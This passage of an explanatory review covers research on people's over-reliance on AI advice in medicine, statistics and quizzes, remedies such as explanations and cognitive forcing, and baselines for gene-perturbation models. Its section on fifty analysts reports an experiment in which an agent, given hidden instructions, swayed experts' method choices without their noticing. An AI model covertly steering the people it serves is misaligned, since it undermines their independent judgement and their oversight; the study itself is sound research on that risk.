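Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored each doctor's reasoning, including the evidence cited and the next steps proposed. Doctors given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

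These averages include the three cases that the researchers did not alter. If both groups did equally well on those, the whole gap comes from the other three, where the share of correct first choices would have fallen from about 90% to about 62%. Wrong recommendations therefore probably misled these doctors often, but the doctors would still have reached the right diagnosis more than half the time. Some may have done so without ever looking at the recommendation.

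People often read a little too much into the trial. It shows that doctors can still be misled by wrong AI output after 20 hours of training, but it had no untrained group, so the training may have helped a lot or not at all. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether doctors do worse with a flawed assistant than with none. The result does fit with other work. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark paper that reviews this literature, describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations also lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy.

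### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Unlike the mammograms, film questions and medical cases, many expert decisions have no single right answer. A statistician, for example, often has to choose between two reasonable methods. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts make these decisions themselves and leave the rest to an AI agent, which is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps.

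Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested the assumption with 50 professional analysts in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that page. The analysts specialised in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what causes what. 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, adds that all of them had passed a test on the subject and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert.

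Each analyst worked for about an hour with Anthropic's agent, Claude Code. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative that sold its members an advisory service, which about 40% of them had bought. The board wanted to know whether to expand or end the service, and would expand it if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board had not defined productivity. To estimate the effect, the analyst had to make four choices, each between two defensible options.

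A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, leave the data undistorted, and change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts knew nothing about this. Without any influence from the agent, they would have sided with it about half the time, but they did so in 86% of the choices. The Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel gives the breakdown in *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

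| Choice | Options | Analysts who went with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally, or larger farms count for more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Change from before enrolment to after it, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Only those that enrolled, or the whole membership | 81% |

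Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to pick an option when their agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (p < .001).

Some analysts had already taken a side before the agent argued for one. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. The 6% serves as a baseline, since people sometimes change their minds unprompted. Because a coin flip determined whether the agent would agree or disagree, the difference between the two rates is a fair estimate of the effect of its disagreement. Herdağdelen and colleagues put that effect at 53 percentage points, again with p < .001.

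The agent had much less direct effect on the final recommendation. Here too, a coin flip decided which way it leaned. 54% of analysts recommended expansion when the agent favoured it, and 36% did when it leaned the other way. Analysts could also recommend a one-year trial, and on a measure that includes this middle option, the estimated effect was 17 points (p = 0.069). *Studio Anthropic*, on the Italian site TecnoAndroid, reports that this p-value comes from the main analysis, which adjusts for participants' characteristics, and that the unadjusted p-value was 0.037. It describes both as one-tailed, meaning the test looked for an effect only in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double them, to about 0.14 and 0.07, both above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

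The researchers also tested whether the agent could get people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. The estimated effect was 23 points (p = 0.110), which is inconclusive in a sample of 50.

According to Obozrevatel's account, one reason for the weaker effect is that by this stage the analysts had a number to compare with a threshold. But the agent had helped influence that number, and each of the four choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, as much as the whole threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned positions on the four choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent seems to have affected the recommendation mostly through the method, several steps before anyone discussed what to recommend.

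Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Several press reports wrongly described the 15% as the share of analysts who admitted taking their arguments from the agent. A statistician justifying a method will normally give reasons for it and may not think to say who suggested it. Some of the arguments are also standard ones that any trained analyst might use, but the nearly verbatim passages suggest that the agent supplied at least some of the reasons along with the choice.

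Another 11 analysts worked without the agent. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, in *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, reports that they took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for analysts with the agent, and that six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The agent may not explain these differences, since the 11 chose to work alone and had less experience on average. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that taking the agent away is the obvious remedy for its influence.

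The 86% figure has other limits. The researchers gave the agent strong positions so that they could measure the effect, and an agent that presented both options evenly would probably sway people less. They studied only one task. According to KIberblick's German report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), they registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Because every participant was an expert, the experiment shows that experts can still be swayed considerably, but not whether novices would have followed the agent even more.

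### Influence and error

The experiment has no over-reliance rate because the analysts received no wrong advice about the four choices. Herdağdelen and colleagues make the same point when they say that the standard approach to over-reliance assumes a known right answer.

An analyst who chose yield per hectare at the agent's urging made a respectable choice. Yield per hectare measures how much more the land produces, while yield per unit of cost measures how much more the farmer gets for the money, and the board had not said which it wanted. People also often take sensible suggestions from colleagues, and nobody calls that an error. TecnoAndroid argues that following a convincing and sound argument doesn't by itself mean giving up one's independence. The 60% who switched may have been open-minded and heard a good argument.

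But the same people would mostly have heard a good case for the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way. The analysts' choices depended heavily on something unrelated to the farms. A board that hires an expert for their judgement might want to know that, even if it would have been content with either method.

Over-reliance matters more when many people use the same system. Suppose unaided analysts would split evenly on each of the four choices, and that the choices are independent. Two analysts working separately would then match on all four about 6% of the time. If both used an agent with the same preferences, and each followed it 86% of the time, they would match about 33% of the time. When analysts disagree, their client learns that the answer depends on the method. Agreement that comes from a shared agent would hide this and look like independent confirmation.

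### When the AI is taken away

Over long use, people who accept wrong answers from AI could plausibly also lose the ability to spot them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems highlight possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced such a system and the three months after.

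Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the AI caused the drop, it did so quickly and despite their experience.

However, the study was observational. It did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and it had no parallel group of centres that continued without it. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Doctors may also have used AI when they expected to find adenomas, which would leave patients less likely to have them for the unaided examinations. The 6-point fall is weak evidence on its own that AI erodes skill, but it is a good reason to run a randomised study.

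Randomised experiments exist for simpler tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some of their 1,222 participants AI help with mathematics and reading comprehension problems, then withdrew it. These participants did better while they had the help, but afterwards they did worse and gave up on more problems than people who had worked alone throughout. The decline appeared after roughly ten minutes of AI use.

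Random assignment in the persistence experiments makes it much more likely that the AI help was the cause. But ten minutes is too short for anyone to lose a skill. A likelier explanation is that people who have just had easy answers find hard work less appealing, and this might wear off by the next morning. The colonoscopy study covers a more realistic length of time, but it did not use random assignment.

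### Rejecting good advice

A long line of research finds that people trust machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose whether to stake a bonus on forecasts from a statistical model or from a human. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. People undervalue human advisers too. A review cited by Marcoccia and colleagues found that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's.

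These findings are compatible with the film quiz, because people may well abandon a machine whose errors they have seen and still accept errors they can't see. Dietvorst's participants watched the model fail, while the people in the film quiz saw a fluent answer and nothing to show that it was wrong.

Expertise can make under-reliance worse. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Experts who habitually discount advice avoid some of its errors but also lose some of its benefits. By contrast, the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study resisted more of the wrong suggestions and did as well as anyone with the right ones, which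 suggests that they could sometimes tell the two apart.

Doctors may also underuse good advice from language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, against 74% for physicians without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had GPT-4 may have relied on it too little, or they may have been too inexperienced at prompting to get its good answers. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave its opinion before or after they did, but the doctors who worked with the AI still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

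*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) asked physicians how far they would rely on AI output in clinical cases. For a model that did not work as an agent, it gives an over-reliance figure of 27.4% (67 cases) and an "AI aversion" figure, for distrust of correct output, of 52.9% (37 cases). The counts imply that the percentages have different denominators, about 245 and 70 cases. The aversion rate is therefore about twice the over-reliance rate, even though physicians accepted wrong output in more cases than they rejected correct output.

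But 67 is 27.4% of about 245, and 37 is 52.9% of 70. If there had been 245 wrong outputs and 70 right ones, the model would have been wrong 78% of the time. It seems more likely that doctors trusted 245 outputs, 67 of which were wrong, and distrusted 70, of which 37 were right. In that case there were 100 wrong outputs, of which doctors trusted 67, and 215 right ones, of which they distrusted 37. The over-reliance rate would be 67% and the under-reliance rate 17%, so the conclusion would be reversed. (These are also statements about what the doctors would do, which may not match what they do with a patient.)

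### How the choice of questions affects the numbers

The film quiz deliberately used questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so nearly any reliance on it was a mistake. When advice is usually good, following it is sensible, and researchers can't easily distinguish sensible delegation from thoughtless acceptance. Bad advice rules out sensible delegation as an explanation, so the quiz cleanly measured how readily people defer.

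Participants received almost no correct advice, so the experiment can't measure the benefits of reliance, or under-reliance. Its accuracy figures also don't show how AI affects accuracy in general. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the character's vehicle but were often right about the rest. The same participants, behaving in the same way, might have scored higher with one of those models than without AI.

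The harm in practice depends on how often the system is wrong as well as how often people accept its errors. If people accept 60% of wrong advice and the system is wrong half the time, as it was for the misled doctors in Pakistan, they will accept 30 errors in every 100 pieces of advice. If the system is wrong 2.3% of the time, they will accept about 1.4.

The 2.3% comes from a trial of an AI system that helps pathologists diagnose lung disease from tissue samples. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read cases with and without the system, and the researchers did not alter the system's errors. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In 477 readings (9.1%), the pathologist was wrong without the system and right with it. Even if every wrong prediction had misled someone, the corrections would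 have outnumbered the new errors by about four to one. Some of the corrections may have come from seeing the case twice.

In another 4,327 readings the pathologist was right both times. That leaves 460, which presumably ended in a wrong diagnosis despite the AI. The AI was wrong in at most 120 readings, so accepting its bad advice caused no more than 120 of these wrong diagnoses. In at least 340, the AI gave the right answer and the pathologist rejected it.

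This doesn't show that pathologists are better than other people at spotting bad advice, because a system that is so rarely wrong gives them few errors to accept. The share of errors that people accept may also change as errors become rarer. People might grow less careful because they have come to trust the system, or they might notice an occasional error more easily. Marcoccia and colleagues call this the main open question about their result, since nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

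## What reduces over-reliance?

Telling people that AI makes mistakes is the simplest remedy, but a 20-hour course did not stop wrong recommendations from misleading the doctors in Pakistan. Researchers have therefore tried changing the advice itself, when people see it, and what they gain by checking it. Several of these measures reduce over-reliance somewhat, but they take time, cost money or reduce the benefit of good advice.

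### Showing the AI's reasons

A user who can see the reasons for an output should be able to reject it when the reasons are bad. Early studies are weak evidence for this, even though people in them did better with explained advice than on their own. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made participants follow it more often would have raised their scores.

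Bansal and colleagues ran their own experiments with 1,626 participants and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Every assisted group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some groups also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the model.

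On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the highlighted words scored 88%. Explanations brought no significant gain on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot, so participants learned to distrust it. The 2026 experiment with several kinds of data, described earlier, also found that explanations did not help people correct wrong advice.

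Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations failed in such studies because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five and catching an error is worth 50 cents. Checking is then worth 10 cents per question on average. If checking means solving the problem from scratch, and a person would want at least 30 cents for that effort, accepting the answer makes more sense. If an explanation makes checking easy enough that they would do it for 5 cents, checking is worthwhile. Highlighted words in a beer review barely reduce the effort, because the reader still has to read the rest to know what the AI overlooked.

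Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test whether explanations reduce over-reliance. Participants had to say which of four exits was the real one, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a coloured line from the start to the suggested exit, and when the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall. The line reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, but made no difference on the small and medium ones. The researchers had expected it to help on the medium mazes too. In later experiments, explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance more than harder ones, such as written directions.

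The coloured line is an unusually good explanation because anyone who follows it to the end knows whether the answer is right, even if the line has nothing to do with how the AI found the exit. Few explanations in medicine or science are like that, though a link to the exact passage in a source or a test that the user can run comes close. An awkward consequence of the cost-benefit account is that if the AI is wrong only one time in 50, checking is worth one cent per question, so even the 5-cent explanation is no longer worth reading.

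### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision so that the person has to think. Medicine has used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to do this. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with AI advice on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

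Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The three worked about equally well. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient when the AI was wrong.

| | Right answer | Followed the AI | Some other mistake |
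|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | | |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% | 26% |

On the meals where the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people without AI did far better. Over all the meals, forcing made almost no difference (57% with it, 56% without). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to about 67% on the meals where the AI was right. Forcing therefore replaced one kind of error with another, which is worth doing when accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

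The evidence is mixed on whether these designs deserve their reputation for being unpopular. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64). Ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system often were slightly lower, but those differences could be due to chance. The stronger finding is that the more participants liked and trusted their system, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. This correlation might show that people dislike being made to think, or only that people who trust an AI follow it more, whatever the design.

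Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with those who enjoy it less. On the full task of choosing both the ingredient to replace and its replacement, cognitive forcing raised the first group's accuracy from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. The second group's improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

More recent work has moved to language models. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies cognitive forcing to AI-assisted writing and warns that too much interruption can tire people and make their work worse. Answering before seeing the AI's answer does not always make much difference, as the trial by Everett and colleagues showed with doctors.

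### Stating how sure the AI is

A confidence figure lets people focus their checking on the doubtful answers, but only if the figure is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. When a calibrated system gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, about 90 are right. If only 70 are right, the system is overconfident, and a user who doesn't check the answers accepts 30 errors while expecting 10.

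Neural networks, the kind of model behind most modern AI, often give poorly calibrated confidence figures. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's figures for the two sets of reviews. They compared the model's confidence with its success rate on a separate set of examples and adjusted the figures to match. Such a correction is reliable only while new cases resemble those examples, so a distribution shift can make it unreliable.

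A model that is right on 84% of reviews would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 84% confidence on every one, but nobody could use that figure to find its mistakes. To be useful, confidence also has to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones, as it mostly was in the Bansal experiments. The model got eight of the 50 reviews in each set wrong, and seven of those eight were among the 25 reviews where its confidence was lowest. The eighth error came with high confidence, so the confidence figure would not have helped anyone find it.

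It is less clear that people use the figures this way. Every assisted group in those experiments saw them, so the results can't show how much the figures helped. In the meal experiment, one group saw the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure, and did not do significantly better than the group that saw only explanations. Bansal and colleagues also tried a design that argued for both answers when confidence was low. People agreed with low-confidence recommendations less often, but rejecting a recommendation helps only if they can find a better answer, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

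### Paying for accuracy and marking each answer

If over-reliance is partly a choice about how much effort to make, rewards should reduce it, and feedback should show people when their trust is misplaced. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested rewards and feedback together in the last of three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. The experiments studied "cognitive surrender", the paper's term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself.

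Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI could chat with GPT-4o about each question. Hidden instructions, assigned at random, made GPT-4o briefly justify either the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

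In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those without AI got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with AI got 71.0% right when the chatbot was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, even though they consulted it on only about half the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People with AI were also more confident than those without it (77.0% versus 65.3%).

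In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. Their accuracy fell, but they followed wrong answers about as often as participants with unlimited time (72.3% against 74.6%).

The third study had 450 online participants. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had got it right. All 450 answered one question without AI for comparison.

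| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode the AI when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

(The first two rows cover only the questions on which people consulted the chatbot.)

This result is better than that of the meal experiment, where forcing seems to have made people reject more good advice as well as more bad. Here people rejected more of the bad advice and accepted more of the good, but they still followed wrong answers more often than not. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy was still about 44 points higher on questions where the chatbot was right than on questions where it was wrong, down only slightly from about 50.

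The last row of the table is less encouraging. Rewards and feedback made people much better at the questions even without AI. A wrong chatbot left people about 12 points below their unaided score without rewards and feedback, and about 19 points below with them. So people improved on the AI's mistakes partly because they tried harder at everything, and the harm from a wrong chatbot, relative to working alone, did not shrink.

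"Surrender" may also be too strong a word. Shaw and Nave recorded participants' answers but not their thoughts, and participants had little reason at first to expect the chatbot to be wrong half the time. The researchers accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible.

Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which of them worked. Higher pay reduced over-reliance in the mazes without feedback, but helped only a little in the film quiz. Feedback is harder to provide in real work because someone has to know the right answer soon afterwards. An employer could solve this by mixing in old cases with known answers.

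### Asking questions instead of giving answers

An assistant can also hold back its answer and ask questions that help the person reach one. The person then does the reasoning, stays in practice, and has less to accept uncritically. This takes longer, and someone in a hurry may want only the answer.

24 Канал's *ChatGPT та Claude можуть послаблювати критичне мислення, виявило дослідження MIT*, a Ukrainian news report, describes a 2026 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 67 people spent four weeks judging whether news headlines and images were real. For some items, they had an assistant based on GPT-4o and connected to Google search. The assistant sometimes gave hints, such as a suggestion to look closely at the police badge in a photograph. People did 21% better with the assistant. By the fourth week, however, they did 15.3% worse without it than they had at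 the start, and about a quarter of them believed they were improving.

The business site Inc. Russia reports that assistants which asked leading questions gave better long-term results than those which supplied an answer immediately. The Macedonian site Meta.mk reports that participants whose assistant told them what to do often agreed because it sounded well informed. Neither outlet gives figures for the comparison or mentions random assignment to the two styles, so asking leading questions is a promising idea with little public evidence behind it. The study also needs a comparison group that judged headlines for four weeks without any AI, because boredom or harder items could explain part of the decline. It measured skill rather than over-reliance, but the two are related because people who can't judge an image alone are less able to notice when the assistant misjudges it.

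### Counting shared evidence once

People can also mistake an AI's agreement for new evidence when it is based on the same information they have. Economists call this correlation neglect.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of a fracture. The X-ray shows a faint line that is four times as likely if the bone is broken, but the patient can move the joint without pain, which is six times as likely if it isn't. The odds of a fracture are then 4 to 6, a 40% chance, so the doctor leans towards no fracture. An AI system that sees only the X-ray reports odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a fracture. If the doctor treats this as independent evidence and multiplies it in, the odds become 16 to 6, a 73% chance. The doctor has then counted the same line twice, and leans towards a fracture without having learned anything new.

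Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model of this at MIT. In it, each side's evidence is a number whose sign shows which answer it favours and whose size shows how strongly (the logarithm of the odds, so that adding the numbers multiplies the odds). The person decides by the sign of

w_H × human evidence + w_A × AI evidence

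where w_H and w_A are weights. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the two are equally capable, the best weight for each is 1/(1 + λ). With no overlap, both count in full, and with half the AI's evidence shared, both count for two thirds. In the fracture example the AI has nothing to add and its best weight is zero.

Someone who neglects the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's gives both full weight. Suppose a person is right 76% of the time alone, and the AI's evidence overlaps theirs by 90%. By the model's formulas, the AI's advice makes this person less accurate if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. If the AI is right more than about 77% of the time, it does better without the person. The two do best together only in the narrow range between these figures. Giving the AI's evidence half weight offers some protection,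 because the advice then does harm only if the AI is right less than about 71% of the time. However, the person also makes less use of a good AI.

(The MIT press release, as carried in WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, claims that a team with high neglect and overlap will do worse than either would alone. In the paper's model of full neglect, the team can fall below the person or below the AI, but never below both.)

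In the paper's own data, however, people lost accuracy by trusting the AI too little. Kong and colleagues reanalysed an experiment called ChatBench, in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, saw a response from GPT-4o or from Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller model, and then gave a final answer. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data ruled out the possibility that workers ignored it completely. Workers gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, the paper's model predicts that ignoring the overlap does harm only when the overlap exceeds about 86%.

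For high-overlap settings, Kong and colleagues suggest training AI to supply what people tend to miss, and adjusting how much people trust the AI in each case. They have not tested either idea on real users, but they simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's whenever the two disagreed. The rule improved accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama. Workers could read Llama's reasoning, which was not available to the rule, and they seem to have used it well.

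### Does a human check improve accuracy at all?

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found, as Kong and colleagues summarise it, that human-AI teams perform worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. By this measure, a team can do much better than the person alone and still count as a failure. Bansal and colleagues had already found the same pattern in the studies they reviewed. The table shows two of those studies alongside their own beer-review experiment and the ChatBench results.

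| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Predicting income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% |
| Exam questions, GPT-4o | 61% | 88% | 85% |
| Exam questions, Llama-3.1-8b | 61% | 79% | 80% |

(The 61% is an average over both groups of workers.) In every row, the person did better with the AI than without it. The pair clearly beat the AI alone only on the beer reviews, where the person and the AI were about equally accurate and had difficulty with different reviews. With GPT-4o, the workers' involvement lowered accuracy by about three points.

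Human review improves on the AI alone only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. An AI that is right 88% of the time gives more than seven right answers for every wrong one, so reviewers must correct its wrong answers at more than seven times the rate at which they change right answers to wrong ones.

In Shaw and Nave's data, people who consulted the chatbot without rewards or feedback overrode 20.0% of its wrong answers and 12.4% of its right ones. Even if every override of a wrong answer produced a right one, these overrides would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 62% of the time. With rewards and feedback, the rates were 42.3% and 7.8%, which raises the limit to about 84%. Many current systems do better than that on questions like those in the table, so even well-motivated reviewers could lower overall accuracy.

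Kong and colleagues conclude that organisations should withhold a weak AI, pair a person with one of comparable ability, and let a strong one work alone. They warn against applying their estimates to medicine or hiring without further testing. The advice also assumes that someone knows how accurate the AI is on the cases at hand and would notice if its accuracy changed.

People can instead check only the answers most likely to be wrong. On the beer reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 it was most confident about. If people had judged only the other 25 themselves, and had been as accurate on those as on the whole set, the combined score would have been about 89%. That matches what they scored on all 50 with the AI's help, with half as many reviews to judge. However, the reviews the AI was less confident about may well have been harder for people too.

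## Does a high score survive a simple baseline and a clean data split?

People need to know how accurate an AI system is to decide how closely to check it. In scientific research, that figure usually comes from a test set up by the system's developers, and two easy checks can show whether it is meaningful. One is to run a baseline, a simple method, on the same test. If it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who predicts "dry" every day is right 90% of the time, so a rain forecast with 90% accuracy is no better than that baseline. The other is to look for data leakage, where information about the test answers reaches the model during training or selection. Both checks work on opaque systems because neither requires knowing how the model produces its output.

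### Predicting how a cell responds

A long dispute in cell biology shows how much a baseline can change how good a model looks. Cells copy the genes they are using into RNA, so biologists can count RNA molecules to measure each gene's activity, or expression. With a tool called CRISPR, they can also turn a chosen gene up or down, which they call a perturbation, and measure how thousands of other genes respond. Humans have around 20,000 genes, which makes about 200 million possible pairs of genes, far too many to test. A model that predicted the results would let laboratories run only the promising experiments, for example in the search for new drugs.

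Several groups have built foundation models for this purpose. A foundation model is first trained on broad data, here the expression profiles of millions of single cells, and then adapted to a particular task. The adapted model takes the names of one or more perturbed genes and predicts the expression of thousands of others.

Three baselines make the same kind of prediction with almost no effort:

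- The no-change baseline predicts that the cell will look like an untreated one.
- The mean baseline predicts the average of all the perturbed cells in the training data, whichever gene the question is about.
- The additive baseline predicts that the change from perturbing two genes together is the sum of the two single changes. In terms of expression, that is (A alone) + (B alone) − (untreated).

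Suppose researchers measure three genes, X, Y and Z, on a logarithmic scale. They have switched on genes A, B and C one at a time and want to predict what happens when A and B are on together.

| | X | Y | Z | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated cells | 5 | 3 | 2 | |
| A on | 7 | 3 | 1 | |
| B on | 6 | 5 | 2 | |
| C on | 5 | 4 | 6 | |
| **A and B on, as measured** | 7 | 5 | 1 | |
| No-change prediction | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |
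| Mean prediction | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.45 |
| Additive prediction | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1.00 |

The error is the square root of the summed squared differences between the predicted and measured values. The additive baseline gets Y and Z right. It gets X wrong, because A adds 2 and B adds 1, but the two together add only 2. Biologists call such a departure from the sum a genetic interaction. Interactions are the main reason to want a model for pairs, since adding up the single changes doesn't require one.

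### Seven deep models against simple arithmetic

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with baselines like these. To test predictions for pairs of genes, they used data from an experiment in which biologists switched on 100 single genes and 124 pairs in a human leukaemia cell line. The models trained on all the single perturbations and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. Across five random splits of the pairs, every model had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline, which used no pair data.

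The additive baseline can't predict interactions, because it only adds up the effects of the single changes, so the researchers tested for interactions separately. Among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, they identified 5,035 interactions, about 4%. They counted a model as predicting an interaction wherever its output differed from the sum by more than a threshold. None of the models found interactions better than the no-change baseline, which differs from the sum wherever the single changes add up to a large effect. The models mostly predicted that a pair would have less effect than the sum. They rarely predicted that a pair would have more, and even more rarely did so correctly.

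Adding up single changes is no help with a gene that nobody has perturbed. For that task Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used the mean baseline and a small linear model:

expression ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Here b is the mean baseline, G describes each measured gene by ten numbers, P does the same for each perturbed gene, and W is a table of weights that combines the two. If every weight is zero, the prediction is the mean. None of the deep models consistently beat either the mean or the linear model. (Two of the seven sat this test out. CPA cannot predict unseen perturbations, and the data lacked most of the genes that scFoundation requires.)

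Geneformer's developers had claimed much more than this, writing that the model had "gained a fundamental understanding of network dynamics" (quoted in Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues' 2026 review of the field, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*). Some of the earlier comparisons had also used weak baselines. In scGPT's original evaluation, the competing linear model seems to have predicted no change for any unseen gene.

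A model can score poorly in a comparison because it was run badly. To guard against this, the 2025 study's researchers asked the developers of all the models to review their code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the paper reports the original ones. However, the researchers limited training to three days per model, which gave scFoundation only five passes through the data. They also used only four datasets, which covered two cell lines.

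Learning from earlier data did help. The linear model that took its description of perturbations from a separate perturbation experiment consistently did best on unseen genes. Gene descriptions that scGPT and scFoundation had learned from general collections of cells helped much less. This suggests that the models lacked data on perturbed cells and that a larger network cannot make up for that.

### When the average scores too well

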